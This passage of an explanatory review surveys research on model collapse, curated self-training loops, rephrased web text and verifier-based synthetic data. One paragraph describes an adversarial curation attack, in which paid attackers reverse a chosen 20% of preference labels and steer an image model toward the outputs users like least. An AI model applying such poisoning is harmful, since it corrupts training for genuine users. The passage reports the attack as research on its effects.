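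The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train models on preferences. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution is proportional to p₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}, so t rounds of curation are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. With curation, the developer needs no reward model and never sees the rejected outputs. But the equivalent penalty weight β shrinks with every round, and after ten rounds it is a tenth of what it was after the first.

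Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r(x)}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where r_max is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model can produce. Users can only improve the average by choosing between better and worse outputs, so progress is fastest when the outputs differ most in reward. The average can't rise above its maximum, however, which means that all the increases together are finite and the variance has to shrink to zero. In the example with two outputs, the variance of the reward falls from 0.25 to 0.045 in three rounds.

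After enough rounds, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie exactly for the highest reward keep their original proportions, but any output with even slightly lower reward is eventually eliminated. This takes longer when the gap is smaller. The preferred output reaches 95% in three rounds with a reward gap of 1, and in 30 rounds with a gap of 0.1. Unfiltered loops lose rare phrases because samples are finite, but curation can also eliminate common outputs, and larger samples don't prevent this. Curation also can't produce anything better than the first model's best outputs.

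Mixing in real data in every round limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then stays above its level in the real data. They also prove that the KL divergence from the real distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K−1)), provided that λ is below 1/(K−1). For K = 4, λ must be below 1/3, so this bound holds only if curated output makes up less than a quarter of the mix. With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as common as it is in the real data.

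A larger share of curated output doesn't necessarily lead to collapse. Real data make up 1/(1+λ) of every training set, so a model that learns the mix accurately produces each kind of output at no less than that fraction of its frequency in the real data. Above the limit, however, the developer loses the guarantee that favoured outputs won't become far too common.

Ferbach and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and used an image classifier to compute the rewards. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds, as the theory predicts.

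Ferbach and colleagues then used a reward that seems neutral, the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was. The average reward rose as before, but some classes became much more common than others. The classifier tends to be more confident about some classes, so selecting for confidence also selected for those classes. A developer who keeps the outputs that a quality model scores highest could introduce the same kind of bias without noticing. When they added real data at λ = 1/2, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward still rose before levelling off. One third of this mix was curated output, well above the share their theorem covers for such a selective filter.

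### Hostile, divided and changing preferences

All of this assumes that users share one fixed set of preferences and choose honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. It proves that the reward for genuine users still rises if the attackers' preferences correlate positively with theirs, but may fall otherwise. On CIFAR-10, an attack that reversed a carefully chosen 20% of preference labels led the model to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Adding real data brought the output closer to the real distribution, but no closer to what users wanted.

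People also disagree in good faith. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that a loop with varied preferences still converges on the outputs with the greatest average appeal. Without real data or another fixed reference, though, a tiny change in the rewards can change the result completely. Two equally popular outputs can coexist indefinitely, but if one gains the slightest advantage, it eventually replaces the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop is stable when reference data make up more than (K−1)/K of the mix, or three-quarters for K = 4, the same limit as in the guarantee by Ferbach and colleagues.

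When models train on each other's output, more curation can backfire. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) paired two image generators, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. They then raised the share of curated data in the first model's training set from 50% to 60%. This made its images warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but less warm when more did, because much of the added curated data then reflected the opposite preference.

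Finally, people's preferences may shift towards what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove that such a loop, without real data, can lock in whichever output has a large enough initial advantage. In their CIFAR-10 test, the model produced over 95% airplanes after 20 rounds when simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and mostly cats when they initially preferred cats. Fixed preferences would probably have led to the same two outcomes, so the test is better evidence of lock-in than of the effect of shifting preferences. With 90% real data in each round, both loops stayed close to an even mix of classes.

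## Is verification necessary, and how much further does it let training scale?

Developers don't need a verifier to prevent collapse, because keeping the old data in the training set can be enough. For the model to keep improving, something also has to supply what it lacks. A verifier can do this, but so can other sources.

### Keeping the old data

In the loops that collapse fastest, each round's output replaces the previous training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which the original data and all earlier output stay in the training set. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple children's stories. With replacement, error on held-out stories rose each round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell, even without a verifier.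 The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with equally large sets of purely new output. In image models, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it.

A model that estimates only an average shows why this works. Suppose each round adds T samples drawn around the current estimate with variance σ². In round i, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its sampling error moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds σ²/(i²T) to the expected squared error. The total is

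$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

If each round's data replaced the earlier data, every round would add the full σ²/T and the sum would grow without limit. Turgeman and Tirer prove that when earlier data are kept, the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value, for batches of any size and with the variance re-estimated each round.

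The error never falls below its starting value. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Collapse to Improvement*. If the new data carry no information about the truth beyond what the first dataset contained, then for any estimate made from the new data, some estimate made from the first dataset alone is at least as good. That estimate is the average of the new estimate over all the synthetic datasets the generator could have produced. Averaging removes the sampling noise and, for the usual convex measures of error, cannot increase the expected error.

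The theorem guarantees that a better estimate exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. A model that learned its data badly the first time might therefore still gain from training on its own output. But accumulation brought no improvement in the paper's test with a small GPT-2-style model and film plots.

Even when error stays bounded, a model can get worse at some skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic maths problems and estimated its mastery of separate skills. The model got better at several skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at some weak ones, such as algebra.

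Turgeman and Tirer prove that if any fixed share of each new batch is real, the estimate converges to the truth, even when nobody knows which samples are real. But if the synthetic share s is above one half, the squared error falls only as N^(−2(1−s)), where N is the total number of samples. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at s = 0.9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at s = 0.99. In their simulations, a pool of a million samples, 90% of them synthetic, was about as informative as a hundred real samples, although it contained 100,000 real ones. A filter that removed the synthetic samples is therefore not strictly necessary for convergence, but it would greatly reduce the data needed. It would have to judge where a sample came from, rather than whether it was correct.

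### Rewriting human text

Outside information can also enter through the prompt. In rephrasing, a language model rewrites a web page as, say, an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the page, and developers usually don't check each rewrite against it.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from Common Crawl, and its output was only lightly filtered, by automatic methods. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text. Textbook chapters that the generator wrote from short outlines did worse than web text, both alone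 and as two-thirds of a mixture. This is consistent with the useful information coming from the source, since an outline contains far less of it than a page. However, the baseline was unfiltered web text, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up poor pages.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, the best of several filtered web collections. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased. The baseline averaged 13.8 points across 12 benchmarks, a low score because the models were small and briefly trained. Rewriting pages as maths problems raised the average to 15.3, and the best format, tables written by a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, raised it to 17.2. The benefit persisted in models of up to 6.2 billion parameters.

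One comparison by Niklaus and colleagues is evidence against the idea that stricter checking gives better data. In a sample of maths problems written by SmolLM2, only 68% had complete solutions, compared with 100% for Qwen 3. Yet models trained on the SmolLM2 data performed better, so a verifier that required complete solutions would have favoured the worse dataset. They attribute the result to the greater variety of the SmolLM2 data. Of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 7,619 began with the same word.

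The measured benefit of synthetic data also depends on the test. Rephrased text improved factual knowledge and reading comprehension but weakened common-sense reasoning, and some formats resemble the benchmarks. This may help explain why studies disagree about SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset. In *It's All Training* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents by 11 to 17 points, even after those models had extra training in the answer format. But Niklaus and colleagues ranked SYNTH below every web collection they tried except a deliberately poor one.

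Researchers also disagree about how the best mixture changes with scale. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%, and that larger models tolerated high shares less well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in training on a trillion tokens, the best synthetic share rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. Since 25% was the highest share tested on the larger model, its optimum could be higher.

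Some developers already use rephrasing on a much larger scale. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text and 800 billion were code. Most of the quality control they describe happens before generation, through the choice of good source pages and code files. They judge the whole data recipe by the finished model's scores, which doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic data.

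### How little verification is enough?

A model has to produce its own answers when there is no trustworthy text to rewrite. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) studied how little outside help it then needs. In each round, the model answers every question k times, and an exact check keeps the correct answers. If none of the k answers is correct, the question goes to a weak labeller, such as a person or another model, which has to get only a share β of these questions right. Nobody checks the labeller's answers. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

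They prove that the error rate on these questions falls to ε or less, with high probability. If the total weight on each round's weak labels is set to ε, the number of rounds needed is

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)+2}{\beta}+1$$

If the labeller is right 10% of the time and the target error is 5%, this comes to 58 rounds. With 7,000 questions, the model would need about 170 attempts at each question per round. The method works because the labeller solves at least a tenth of the remaining questions each round. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the model produces it often enough that repeated sampling finds it and the check keeps it.

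The result allows a poor labeller but requires a perfect check, so it doesn't show that imperfect verification is enough. The labeller must also keep its 10% success rate as the remaining questions get harder. The proof assumes a model that can memorise its training data exactly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new questions.

Amin and colleagues investigated new questions in experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school maths (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP).

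| Training data | Rounds | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All of the model's answers | 5 | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Correct answers only | 5 | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers plus weak labels | 5 | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 1 | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. The weak labels added 7.5 points in maths and almost nothing in programming, where there were only 374 training tasks. The labeller was a copy of the starting model and was allowed 56,000 attempts per round at the questions the current model had failed. In the version shown here, it passed along every correct answer it found, so it also used the answer key. When half of its labels were wrong, the maths score was still 43.8%.

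*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that error grows exponentially in a training loop without enough real data. It also proves that a model can prevent this without an outside check by filtering its output according to its own confidence, even if it trains only on synthetic data. The proof guarantees stability but not improvement. The filter is also useful only while confidence tracks correctness, and self-training tends to make models overconfident (*Temperature, Not Knowledge*, 2026). Llama-2 did improve by selecting among its own news summaries in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, but most of the articles summarized were new to it.

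Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, offer a way to compare these cases. Let X be the task, D the training data, S any outside signal, such as a verifier's verdicts, and Z the trained model. If training uses only D and S, then

$$I(X;Z)\;\le\; I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

where I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about X. Without an outside signal the last term is zero, so training cannot give the model more information about the task than its data contained. In rephrasing, the source page supplies the new information. In the experiments by Amin and colleagues, it was the answer key. Confidence filtering supplies none.

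Mutual information is useful for tracing facts, but it is a weak guide to skill because it doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. For example, the axioms of arithmetic already determine whether a proof is valid. A proof checker may therefore add no information to a dataset that contains the axioms, but its verdicts can still be extremely useful for training. So the bound rules out new facts from a closed loop but still allows new abilities. A model without any outside signal might get better at using what it has already learned, as the larger models did when they checked their own answers in the tests by Song and colleagues.

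### Checks in practice

Mathematics and programming have the most reliable checks. According to Li and colleagues, developers currently compare a model's final answer with a known one and keep the reasoning if the two match. They check every step of formal proofs with a program called Lean. They run generated code against tests, often in an isolated environment where the model can also use tools. A formal proof check comes closest to an oracle, but it doesn't detect errors in translating the original problem into formal language.

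Essays, advice and conversation have no such check, so developers use a stronger teacher model, a written set of principles or a fixed scoring guide instead. Li and colleagues argue that this standard must not change along with the model. When they trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, without an outside scoring guide, it accepted fewer of the same answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Anthropic avoids this in a system for long programming tasks, where one agent writes code and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates it.

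Developers also use synthetic data selectively. *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, a 2024 article in Transformer, reports that Meta used it in Llama 3.1 to fill gaps where human examples are rare or expensive, such as long documents, less common languages and web search. The article also describes companies checking such data with automated tests or human reviewers.

### When human text runs out

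AI developers could exhaust the supply of new human text as early as 2028, Transformer reported, though the researcher Pablo Villalobos thought the 2030s more likely. Rephrasing existing text would postpone that date but not remove the limit. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text plus up to 32 rewrites of each document. The rewrites improved the model as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting model-written explanations between parts of the document raised it to 1.80.

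If training sets doubled in size every year, a factor of 1.8 would equal about ten months of growth. The gain may be smaller for leading models. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on far more text than the model it was helping, whereas the developer of a leading model has no generator trained on more text than its own model. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist when a model rewrites its own training data, but they did not train a generator from scratch to test this.

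Training on checked answers could scale further, because a model can produce correct solutions that no person has written down. The main limits would then be computing power, the supply of suitable problems and the quality of verifiers, rather than the amount of available text.

Computing power matters because rejected answers have to be generated too. If a verifier accepts 5% of answers, one million accepted answers require 20 million generated ones. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 20 billion tokens generated for 1 billion kept. Niklaus and colleagues generated about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour with their 1.7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, generating the answers would take about 600 GPU-hours. At the 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour that they list for an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take about 18,000. Checking the answers would take additional compute.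 If harder problems lower the acceptance rate to 0.5%, the number of generated tokens and the GPU-hours needed to generate them rise tenfold.

The verifier also needs to be more accurate when the acceptance rate is low. Suppose that only 4% of the 20 million answers are correct, and that the verifier keeps all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 800,000 correct answers and 192,000 wrong ones, so almost a fifth of the accepted data are wrong. More computing power doesn't fix this, and over repeated rounds it can make the model more likely to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

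The problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Luo and colleagues used the same outside model to check answers for every method they compared, so their results show how much the choice of problems matters. Qwen-3-4B averaged 71.1% on four benchmarks before training. Training on ordinary generated problems raised the average to 71.2%, human data to 71.9%, and problems aimed at the model's weaknesses to 72.9%.

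None of these experiments establishes a scaling law for verified data at frontier scale. Kang and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to rephrased and textbook-style text, and they say the trends still need testing on models above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Feng and colleagues did use verified data, but their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Yunzhen Feng told Transformer that synthetic data would probably continue to produce better models, though possibly with smaller returns than human data. Transformer also reported that nobody had yet tried it at the necessary scale. Arcee has since trained a model closer to that size, but most of its synthetic data were rewritten human text, so it doesn't test whether verified answers can replace human text when that runs out.
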